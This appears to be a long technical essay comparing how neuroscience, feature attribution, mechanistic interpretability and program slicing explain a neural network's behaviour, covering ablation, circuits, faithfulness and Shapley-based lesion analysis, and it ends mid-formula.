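# Comparing explanation methods from neuroscience, feature attribution, mechanistic interpretability and software analysis

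## The four traditions and what they explain

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a complex system behaves as it does. Four research traditions have such methods, each developed for a different object. Neuroscientists work out which parts of a brain support which abilities. Researchers in feature attribution score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by their influence on a classifier's decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Software analysts trace how the statements of a program affect its results. An artificial neural network has brain-like units, takes inputs, performs computations and runs as a program, so people can apply methods from all four traditions to it, although comparing the results is harder.

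A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, receives "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are" rather than "is". Specialists from the four traditions would explain this choice differently. A neuroscientist silences the network's units a few at a time and produces a lesion map, which shows where damage disrupts the choice of verb. A specialist in feature attribution produces a heat map that colors each word by its influence on the choice, with "keys" in bright red and "cabinet" in pale blue. A mechanistic interpretability researcher draws a circuit, a diagram of a few internal components with arrows between them. A software engineer treats the running network as a program and returns a slice, the set of operations that the output "are" depended on. Deciding which explanation is best requires a test for comparing them.

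The four answers don't settle the matter, since one is about words and another is about operations. Even methods within one tradition can disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six leading attribution methods on four datasets and eight predictive models and found that they often disagreed. In interviews, 84% of practitioners said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way of resolving them.

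### Networks, parts and interventions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

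The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The network computes new activations for each input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer adds to the numbers in these lists, using attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the positions it can draw on, then adds in a mix of their information in those proportions. At the position of "cabinet", a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and so bring across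 the fact that the subject is plural. The MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Because the layers add their results to a shared list, researchers can break the final list down into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

A part is any unit that an explanation can name, such as an input word, a neuron, an attention head, a connection or a program statement. The choice of unit matters, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that researchers often talk about mechanisms without stating which basic units the mechanisms consist of. A behaviour is the output, on a stated set of inputs, that someone wants to explain. In the example, it could be the choice of "are" in this one sentence or correct verbs across a thousand sentences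 of the same kind. The parts that matter may differ between these two behaviours.

To find out whether a part matters, a researcher intervenes on it, deliberately changing it and watching the behaviour. The most common intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the part's activation, lets the later computation proceed as usual, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the usual replacement values: zero, the part's average over many inputs, the original value with random noise added, or the part's value on a different input. In the example, the different input could be "The key to the cabinet", which changes only the number of the subject.

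The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. A head's activation might be large and almost the same for every sentence. Setting it to zero may wreck the network's output, because later layers rely on that constant. Setting it to its average changes almost nothing, and only this ablation shows that the head carries no information about singular and plural.

### The traditions in outline

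Neuroscientists usually ask which part of the brain supports which function. He et al. survey their methods for an audience of AI researchers. Localisation studies compare activity during two contrasting tasks, such as looking at faces and looking at objects. Selectivity studies chart which inputs a single neuron or region responds to. Decoding studies fit a statistical model to recover information from recorded activity. Lesion studies examine which abilities fail and which remain after damage to a region. These methods typically produce a map from parts to functions.

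A major handicap of the neuroscience tradition is its limited access to the brain. Experimenters depend on natural injuries, magnetic stimulation of the human brain and, in animals, lesions and neurons that can be switched off with light. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that near-complete recordings of an animal's individual neurons existed at the time only for a small worm and for zebrafish. In an artificial network, a researcher with the right permissions can read every weight and activation without noise and overwrite any of them. Methods that neuroscientists designed for scarce data can therefore be used under far better conditions in artificial networks than in brains.

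Feature attribution developed around classifiers, especially image classifiers. It explains one output at a time by giving each feature of the input a score for how strongly it drove that output. The scores are often shown as a heat map. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by technique. Occlusion, a perturbation method, covers patches of an image with grey squares and records how much the prediction changes. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. A third approach fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input and uses its coefficients as the scores.

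Occlusion works on any system a researcher can run, but it needs about one run per feature. Gradients take only one or a few passes through the network, but the researcher must be able to differentiate it. Neither method explains what happens between input and output. The heat map can show that "keys" mattered, but not how the network got from a plural noun to a plural verb.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to fill that gap, today mostly for transformer language models. Researchers study how the network computes the behaviour, and they often describe the answer as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components together with the connections that carry information between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work. Some researchers collect a set of prompts that exercise one ability and search for a minimal set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces the network's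 performance on it. Others follow a single prompt through the network to a single output. Both approaches require access to the activations and the ability to change them, which outside users of a commercial model often lack. They also take a lot of computing and researchers' time, and most current methods explain how the model produces one token, not a whole answer.

Software analysis has the advantage that programs are already written in readable statements, but there are too many statements to read them all. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) formalised the way programmers debug, which is to start from the faulty behaviour, work back to the code responsible and ignore the rest. The user picks a variable and a line, and an algorithm works backwards to collect the statements that could affect the variable's value there. These statements form a slice. Weiser's example is a twelve-line program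 that computes two numbers, TOTAL and SUM. The slice for TOTAL leaves out the statements that set SUM, but it still runs and produces the same TOTAL.

Slicing needs the source code. Dynamic slicing also needs a record of one execution, and keeps only the statements that could have caused the result in that run. Delta debugging, a related method described in *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (2024), works on the test input instead of the code. It cuts a failing input down to a smaller one that still makes the program fail. Slicing works poorly on neural networks because almost any weight in a densely connected network can affect almost any output, so a slice of everything that could matter contains nearly the whole network.

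### Sufficient, necessary, superfluous

However different the formats, each specialist ends up claiming that certain parts account for the behaviour. Three questions apply to any such claim.

To test whether the named parts are sufficient, a researcher keeps them, ablates everything else and measures how much of the behaviour survives. To test whether they are necessary, the researcher ablates only those parts and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. A part is superfluous if the remaining parts on the list still produce the behaviour without it.

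Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different answers. Suppose that two attention heads both pass on the information that "keys" is plural, and that either is enough. Each head is then sufficient, given the rest of the route to the output, but neither is necessary, because the network still gets the verb right with one of them removed. A lesion map made by silencing one head at a time would show no effect for either. Suppose instead that one head finds the subject and another detects that it is plural. Removing either makes the network get the verb wrong, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. In real networks, other components can also compensate for an ablated one, which He and colleagues call self-repair, so a component that the network normally relies on can appear unnecessary.

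A single type of experiment is therefore weak support for a general claim. Lesions provide evidence about whether a part is necessary for a behaviour. As He and colleagues point out, replacing a part's activation with its activation from another input can show that changing the part is enough to change the behaviour, but the same behaviour might also come about in another way.

Sufficiency alone is too weak a test, because the complete system always passes it. Weiser notes in his fuller 1984 paper, also called *Program Slicing*, that every program is a valid slice of itself. A useful explanation has to be smaller than the thing it explains, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the slice with the fewest statements for every program. Practical slicers keep any statement that might matter, so their slices may be larger than necessary.

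### Plausible and faithful

How convincing an explanation looks does not help answer any of the three questions. A reader who sees "keys" in bright red will probably accept the heat map, because "keys" is the subject of the sentence and English verbs agree with their subjects. But that checks the map against English grammar, not against the network, which may produce "are" after any opening of the form "The … to the …". In that case, "keys" had no influence and the map is wrong. Changing "keys" to "key" and running the network again would quickly expose the mistake, but studying the map more closely would not.

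Barez and colleagues report that some attribution methods are insensitive to the network's learned parameters. If an attribution map stays much the same when the network changes, it cannot be explaining what that network learned. Zhang and colleagues add that gradient-based methods sometimes do no better than random baselines. Explanations of internal parts have the same weakness. Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a unit with a striking set of such inputs may be irrelevant to the behaviour under study. Neuroscientists face the same problem in brain imaging. Regions of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, but He and colleagues report that researchers still dispute whether those regions help to cause deception.

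Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the system does, as opposed to what people expect of it, but this definition is too loose to score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a tighter definition for attribution scores, which are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. It adds a demanding second condition, that training must have prepared the network for the altered states the interventions create. Otherwise the test may measure how the network reacts to strange inputs. Many ordinary ablations would fail this condition, which is a reason to read their results with some care. More generally, a claim that an explanation is faithful needs to specify the interventions, the inputs and how close the match must be.

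Of the four traditions, software analysis has the strictest standard for an explanation. By definition, a program slice must reproduce the chosen values exactly on every input for which the original program halts. Lesion maps, heat maps and circuits come with no such guarantee, so researchers have to show by experiment that they explain the behavior.

Plausibility still has some value, since an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use. Barez and colleagues treat human understanding and causal validity as separate dimensions of evaluation, which seems right. They complain that the field tends to reward explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful".

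### General methods and partial comparisons

A method is general-purpose if people can apply it to many systems without knowing beforehand how those systems work. Ablation is general-purpose because it needs only a list of parts and a behaviour to measure. Searching a network for a known algorithm is less widely applicable, because researchers must already know what to look for. He and colleagues mention small networks trained on tasks such as modular division, where researchers knew what mathematical structure to expect and could look for it in the activations. For most tasks, nobody has such an algorithm. Even general-purpose methods rely on assumptions, since someone still has to choose the parts, the inputs and the replacement values.

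Existing comparisons cover only some of the four traditions. Zhang and colleagues compare feature attribution with methods that score training data and methods that score internal components, and conclude that all three share the same core techniques. They do not cover neuroscience or software analysis. Mineault and colleagues pair ten kinds of analysis in neuroscience with counterparts in mechanistic interpretability, and He and colleagues group tools from both fields by whether they concern what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, or the physical parts that carry it out. Mueller and colleagues compare the units used in causal studies of networks, and find that most studies use their own evaluations, which makes it hard to compare techniques. No study appears to have applied methods from all four traditions to one system and scored them on the same tests.

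There is a case for keeping the fields separate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each area has separately developed its own aims and good practices, and that it is easier to compare a method with closely related ones, for instance component attribution with techniques for pruning networks. This case is strong when two methods explain different things, but much weaker when four specialists all claim to explain why the network wrote "are".

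## Choosing the question and putting the answers in one form

Two specialists who explain the network's choice of "are" may disagree only because they answered different questions. For example, one may have studied a single sentence and the other a thousand, or one may have set the output of the silenced heads to zero and the other to its average. Anyone comparing their methods therefore has to choose the question first and use every method to answer it.

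### Choices that come before the methods

Measuring a behaviour requires a metric, a number that rises and falls with it. For the verb example, a researcher could count how often the network ranks "are" above "is", or take the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Suppose ablating a head lowers the probability of "are" from 95% to 60%. The logarithmic metric shows a large effect, but the count doesn't change because the network still ranks "are" above "is".

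The test inputs need both singular and plural subjects. If every subject is plural, the test can't detect a network that always writes "are" or show where a better network reads the subject's number.

Attribution methods differ largely in decisions like these. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes any method that removes features in terms of three choices: how it removes them, which behaviour it analyses and how it summarises each feature's influence. A shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), counts 26 methods that fit this description.

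Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which kind of neural network part to study, because more specific parts are also more numerous. A network has few layers, so even a slow method can cover all of them, but each layer does many jobs. Attention heads are more specific, though most still have several roles. Neurons are the smallest natural unit and easy to go through one by one, but a single neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often correspond better to human concepts, but there are infinitely many of them, and researchers usually have to train extra parameters to find them.

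Mueller and colleagues also give the standard formula for the effect of one part, known as its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is the metric, x is the input and z is the part. The part has the value z₁ in a normal run, and "do" means that the researcher sets it to the replacement value z₂. The formula is a useful checklist because computing the effect requires choosing the metric, the input, the part and the replacement value.

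The replacement value is the easiest of these to choose carelessly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and averages both push the network too far from any activations it could really have. Taking the value from another input avoids this but narrows the question. Using the value from "The key to the cabinet" tests only what the head carries about singular and plural. A head that marks the position of the subject would carry the same information in both sentences, so it would seem irrelevant even if the network depended on it.

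### One network, several correct answers

A small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on treating explanations as statistical estimates, shows how much depends on these choices. To restate it with the verb example, let X be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. Two heads, A and B, each copy X. The network writes "are" if at least one head has the value 1, and "is" otherwise. The possible explanations are A alone, B alone, both heads, or neither.

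To test an explanation, a researcher keeps the heads it includes, sets the others to 0 and counts how often the output differs from the full network's. Keeping A, B or both causes no errors, so these three explanations tie. Keeping neither makes the network write "is" every time, which is wrong for every plural subject. Preferring smaller explanations rules out the pair but doesn't break the tie between A and B, which are interchangeable.

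The paper also works out the case where the explanation must predict the output after someone forces a head to a value. The other variations below follow from the same arithmetic.

| Set-up | Explanations without errors |
|---|---|
| Singular and plural subjects; other heads set to 0 | A; B; A and B |
| Singular subjects only | All four, including "neither" |
| Other heads set to 1 instead of 0 | A and B |
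| Explanation must also predict the output when a researcher forces one head to 0 or 1 | A and B |
| A and B count as a single part | That single part |

Forcing a head separates the candidates because an explanation that names only B implies that A makes no difference. When a researcher forces A to 1 on a sentence with a singular subject, the network outputs "are", but that explanation predicts "is". The rows of the table all describe the same network and differ only in the question.

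*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of an intervention can have the same effect. In noising, a researcher runs the network on a plural sentence and overwrites one head with its value from a singular sentence. The other head is enough by itself to produce "are", so neither head seems to matter. In denoising, the researcher starts from the singular sentence and inserts one head's plural value. Either head's value changes the output to "are", so both seem to matter. If the network needed both heads to write "are", noising would find both and denoising would find neither. Someone who doesn't know in advance how the parts combine should run both tests.

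### Queries, admissible explanations and discrepancy

*The Dead Salmons* turns these choices into a formal scheme with three ingredients. One is a distribution μ over causal queries, which are well-defined questions about the system, such as what it would output if someone forced a head to zero. Another is a class of admissible explanations, for instance all circuits or all lists of scores. The last is a discrepancy D, which measures how far an explanation's answer is from the true one. The error of an explanation e is then

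L(e) = E[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ

C is the system together with its distribution of inputs, q(C) is the true answer to query q, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. In practice, a researcher draws many queries, runs the system to get the true answer to each, derives another answer from the explanation, and averages the gap between the two answers over all the queries.

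If the lowest error within the class is high, no explanation of that kind describes the system well, and a better search won't help. If several explanations share the lowest error, the task is not identifiable, and the report should list all of them. When some explanation in the class answers every query correctly, adding queries can only shrink the list of perfect explanations, as happened with the two heads.

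The scheme covers very different kinds of explanation. The table includes a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The entries for attributions, probes and circuits come from *The Dead Salmons*, and those for the slice come from Weiser's definition.

| Explanation | Queries | Admissible explanations | Discrepancy |
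|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | What is the output when features near this input change? | Lists of scores that add up | Gap between the network's output and the sum of the scores |
| Probe | Which property goes with these activations? | Linear or other simple classifiers | Classification error |
| Circuit | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network's parts and connections | Distance between the two output distributions |
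| Slice | What value does the chosen variable have at the chosen line? | Programs made by deleting statements | 0 if the values are identical, 1 if not |

In this form, some familiar scores turn out to measure different things. A probe's 95% accuracy measures what the activations contain, whether or not the network uses it, while a circuit's 95% measures how much of the behaviour it preserves. The strict standard for slices requires zero error on every query, while a circuit usually needs only low error on average.

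The scheme doesn't stop researchers from choosing queries that favour the method they prefer. *The Dead Salmons* concedes this and asks researchers to report their choice so that readers can judge it. The risk is considerable when comparing four traditions, because each tradition's usual test suits its own kind of output. It's safer to fix the queries before seeing any results, and to include some queries that no method relied on to build its explanation.

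### Turning scores into sets

The simplest way to compare a list of scores with a circuit is to turn the list into a set. The researcher ranks the parts by score, keeps the top k and tests them the same way as the circuit. Since a larger set will usually preserve more of the behaviour, k should equal the size of the circuit. Otherwise, a set of 40 heads from a lesion map would have an unfair advantage over a circuit of 15.

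If no circuit or slice fixes the number of top-ranked items to use, k, the researcher can vary it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ranks the earlier steps of a model's written reasoning by their influence on a later step. It removes the top k steps and plots the fall in the later step's log probability against k, for k up to 20% of the steps. The area under the curve summarises the ranking in one number, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

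Equal counts are only fair if the parts are of the same kind. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a network model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. The parts could be the 64 cell types or the 604 classes of connection between them. In six versions of the model, a search found a working circuit after adding between four and nine cell types to a fixed core. Those types brought in 71 to 164 connections, and Dhawan could then delete most of these, leaving 13 to 31. Nine cell types can look simpler than 31 connections because switching on one cell type switches on many connections at once. Comparisons should therefore measure size in the finest unit that all the methods share.

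### One graph for inputs, heads and operations

Comparing methods that identify different kinds of parts requires a common way to describe those parts. The network's computation graph can provide one. Its nodes are the values that the network computes, and its arrows show which values feed into which. Mueller and colleagues treat both inputs and internal components as nodes in such a graph, so the formula for the indirect effect applies to the word "keys" as well as to a head in the tenth layer. Slices can also be described this way if they consist of operations from one run of the network. A slice of the source code would be too coarse, because a single line of code often computes all the heads in a layer.

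Attribution methods can also score internal nodes, as Barez and colleagues note, but they have to be adapted to do so. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes several versions for internal parts. One, called conductance, still moves the input but counts only the portion of the gradient that flows through the part. Another moves the part's own activation, as if it were an input. Because these calculations differ, a report that gives "integrated gradients" for a head should specify the version.

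### Predicting new interventions

A researcher can ask what each explanation implies about an experiment that nobody has run yet, instead of converting every output to the same format. Additive scores imply that the effect of ablating several parts is the sum of their scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a method, COAR, that makes predictions this way. A circuit implies that changes outside it do not affect the behaviour, and a slice implies the same about changes to the statements it omits. A probe implies nothing about interventions unless the researcher also assumes that the network uses what the probe detects.

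*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) applied such a test to directions in language models. It compared gradient-based attributions and probe coefficients with the measured effects of pushing activations along a direction. For small pushes of a quarter of a standard deviation, the attributions closely matched the measured effects and were more accurate than the probe coefficients in every case. For pushes five times as large, the attributions were very inaccurate in most cases. A score that is accurate for small changes can therefore be misleading for an ablation, which is usually a large change.

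This approach is the fairest of the conversions because it keeps all the detail in an explanation and penalises only false predictions. It also requires the most runs, since every new intervention needs its own.

### What conversion loses

A ranking gives each part one number and doesn't show how parts work together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account of n parts would need interventions on all 2ⁿ subsets of them, which is more than a billion for 30 parts. Averaging over subsets doesn't recover the lost information. Shapley values, a method from game theory, score a part by its average contribution when it joins each possible group of other parts. In the example of the two heads, the behaviour counts as 1 if the network writes "are" and 0 if it doesn't. Each head scores ½ if either one is enough, and also if the network needs both, so the scores don't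 distinguish these opposite mechanisms.

The loss is large in practice. Dhawan measured the effect of removing each of the 604 connections, so the ranking contained no estimation error. Dhawan then kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the model still responded correctly to at least six of eight moving patterns. This took a median of 320 connections, more than half the network. A method can therefore rank individual parts perfectly and still yield a poor circuit because of how the ranking is converted into a circuit.

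A slice either includes an operation or leaves it out, so a slice of 200 operations can't be cut to the best 50 without a ranking from another source. It's better to keep the whole slice and compare it with sets of the same size from other methods. When methods used different replacement values, comparing the sets they select is also safer than comparing the sizes of their scores. In Dhawan's experiments, scores designed for one replacement value still ranked the important connections near the top when another was used, but they predicted the sizes of the effects poorly.

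Converting an explanation of the input into another form does not make it answer a question about the inside of the network. *Noise-Robust Quantum State Characterization for Remote State Preparation with Deep Learning* (2026) ranked the input features of a network in three ways. Two rankings measured each feature's influence on the network as a whole, one by scrambling features and the other by integrated gradients. The third measured each feature's influence through one attention head, and it tended weakly toward the reverse order of the other two. These results are compatible because a feature can strongly affect the output through other parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues give a case with higher stakes, in which input attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive feature but an analysis of components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. Researchers can run the same tests on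 both kinds of explanation by placing them on one graph, but a low score for the word "keys" and a high score for a head can both be correct.

### The same outputs or the same steps

An explanation can predict every output in a test correctly and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose all the test sentences resemble "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". One explanation is that the network finds the subject and determines whether it is singular or plural. Another is that it checks whether the second word ends in "s". Both predict the correct verb for every test sentence. Their predictions differ only for sentences like "The children near the door", where the subject is plural but doesn't end in "s".

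In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement between an explanation's outputs and the network's "behavioural faithfulness". They contrast this with "explanatory faithfulness", which also depends on how closely the intermediate activations the explanation gives for each layer match the network's own, over a stated distribution of inputs.

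This definition requires the network to contain something definite to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the behaviour in terms of the structures that the network has learned. They defend its existence with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the best scientific theories are probably close to the truth because their accurate new predictions would otherwise be a miracle. Trained networks also make accurate predictions on data they were not trained on. By the same reasoning, their internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world, and there is a real computation to discover.

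The argument then applies again, to the researcher's own explanation. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses these activations to represent something, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong about how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanatory faithfulness is well defined, that researchers can gather evidence for it and that the ur-explanation is unique. They cite the known account of a network trained on modular arithmetic as a success, and admit that some other explanations do less well layer by layer.

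The argument gives good support for the claim that matching the steps is meaningful and is stronger evidence than matching the outputs, but it supports much more weakly the claim that only one account of the steps is correct. A network's success suggests that its internal states track something real, but two different accounts of those states could both predict them well. *The Dead Salmons* makes this objection to attempts to recover the one true algorithm. The evidence has to single out that algorithm, and often many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for faithfulness and small size.

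The definition also doesn't exclude useless explanations on its own. A complete record of the network's calculations matches every activation perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is rarely a good explanation. They also accept that what to leave out depends on the user's purpose, the precision required and how precision is measured. There may still be a single ideal explanation that all the useful ones approximate, but a comparison can score only the approximations.

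Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness should therefore have separate scores, and some methods can be scored on only one of them. A heat map over words describes no intermediate steps, so it can't be checked against what the layers compute. Researchers can test a circuit for both kinds of faithfulness, especially if they swap internal values between inputs, as in work on causal abstraction. A slice keeps the program's original statements and therefore many of its original steps, but Weiser's guarantee covers only the variable and line that the user picked.

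## Methods from neuroscience

Neuroscientists can record activity in a part of the brain to find which stimuli and actions it correlates with, or interfere with the part to find which behaviours depend on it. The resulting maps may look alike, but a map that is accurate about correlation can be wrong about dependence, and vice versa.

### Tuning curves and decoding

To draw a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plots a neuron's average firing rate at each value. A peak at 45 degrees means the neuron fires most for lines at that angle. The method also works on an artificial neuron, with its activation in place of the firing rate.

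In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip ran a game. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted the transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel.

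A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. A tuning curve doesn't show whether a part computes a property, comes before or after the computation, or merely varies with the property.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a part because its activity barely changes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to continue a chaotic series of numbers, then lesioned its neurons in many combinations. The activity of neuron 32 barely fluctuated, yet the neuron contributed a great deal to the output because later operations transformed its weak signal.

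Decoding predicts a stimulus from recorded activity, usually by combining the activity of many parts. The researcher trains a classifier on some recordings and tests it on new ones. Accuracy above chance shows that the activity contains information about the stimulus. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential case in which Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of lines from scans of the primary visual cortex. Each point in such a scan covers roughly 40,000 neurons that respond most strongly to different orientations, so the point as a whole should respond almost equally to all of them. But some points responded slightly more to certain orientations, and a linear classifier could combine these weak signals to predict the orientation correctly. Probing a neural network applies the same method to its activations.

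Failed decoding shows only that a particular classifier could not find the information in a particular kind of recording. One team could decode the spatial layout of a scene from the parahippocampal place area, a brain region, but not what kind of scene it was, and concluded that the region represents layout only. De-Wit and colleagues object that a handful of neurons, too few for a scanner to detect, might carry the missing information.

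### Information that the system uses

Many researchers treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the brain represents the decoded information. *Decoding the Brain* calls this view the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false, because a classifier may pick up a pattern in brain activity that no other part of the brain responds to.

De-Wit and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate the problem. A wire connects its temperature gauge to the heater. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater on if it was off, or off if it was on. An engineer could measure the current perfectly and still not know its effect without knowing how the heater responds to it. De-Wit and colleagues argue that neuroscientists tend to ask what the experimenter can learn from a signal, when they should ask how the rest of the cortex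 can use it.

There is good evidence that information can be decoded from a brain or an artificial network even when the system does not use it for the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of human vision in which an object's category was decodable across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Fakhar and colleagues cite another study that found task-related information in regions of the macaque brain that played no causal role in the task. Hu and colleagues also report that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

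To find out whether a system uses some information, a researcher has to remove or change that information and check whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected. Suppose a probe can detect from one layer of a language model whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher changes the layer's activations until the probe's output is "singular", then runs the rest of the network. If the network now outputs "is", it probably used something close to what the probe detected. If it still outputs "are", the result is less clear, because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* uses a similar strategy in monkeys. It measures signals related to the animals' decisions before and after silencing nearby neurons, to separate the causal part of those signals from the rest.

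### Lesioning every transistor

Jonas and Kording could lesion every transistor on the chip, whereas brain researchers can rarely lesion more than a few parts of a brain. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and counted the game as having failed to start if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Result of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
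| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the last row form simple devices, such as circuits that add two numbers, and no device is specific to a game. Calling them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors would therefore be "grossly misleading", according to Jonas and Kording. A lesion stops only Donkey Kong if, among the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs the device while starting up. A different selection of games would probably produce different labels, so a label depends as much on the experimenters' choice of games as on the transistor.

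The 1,565 transistors without an effect are no easier to interpret. Some may have a backup. The test ended with the first frame, so others may do nothing until later in the game. The replacement value matters here too, because a transistor that is harmless when stuck on could break the game when stuck off.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. A transistor whose loss disrupted only addition would then be a good candidate for part of an adder. They add that they would also have benefited from controlling exactly which code the chip ran during each lesion, or from knowing in advance that processors contain adders and searching for one. For the verb example, this supports testing pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular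 or plural, because general text would draw on many abilities at once.

How far the result applies to brains is debatable. Jonas and Kording admit that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip, which should make a lesion map more informative. They still see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains, which also consist of many interacting modules. The safer conclusion is that even a complete and noiseless lesion map can fail to explain the computation. The recording methods also failed to explain it. One technique compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals to operate, but finding them reveals little about how it processes information.

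### Double dissociation

A patient with a brain injury who fails a difficult task but passes an easy one may have less overall capacity rather than a specific impairment. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to area B does the reverse. A difference in task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because each function survives one of the injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Researchers infer from this that the two areas are relatively independent.

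The inference assumes that the brain consists of fairly separate modules. Without that assumption, a double dissociation shows that two behaviours depend on the two parts to different degrees, but not that either part is dedicated to one behaviour. For example, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would meet the definition, although both belong to general-purpose circuits. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

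Double dissociations also compare lesions made one at a time, so they miss parts that can substitute for each other. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, produces rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, reports that destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit in these movements, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Similarly, according to *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, animals gradually recover from the loss of part of the primary visual cortex, and they can still detect objects after losing only the colliculus. With both lesions, they are completely blind in the part of the visual field that both affect.

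### Many lesions at once

These examples suggest lesioning parts in every possible combination, but a researcher then needs a way to summarise all the results. Multi-perturbation analysis does so with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. (Some feature attribution methods use it to score inputs.) Let v(S) be the system's score when only the parts in the set S are intact. What part i adds to that set is

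Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The Shapley value γᵢ averages this difference over all n! orders in which someone could restore the n parts of a completely lesioned system:

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ Δᵢ(Sᵢ(R)), summed over all orders R

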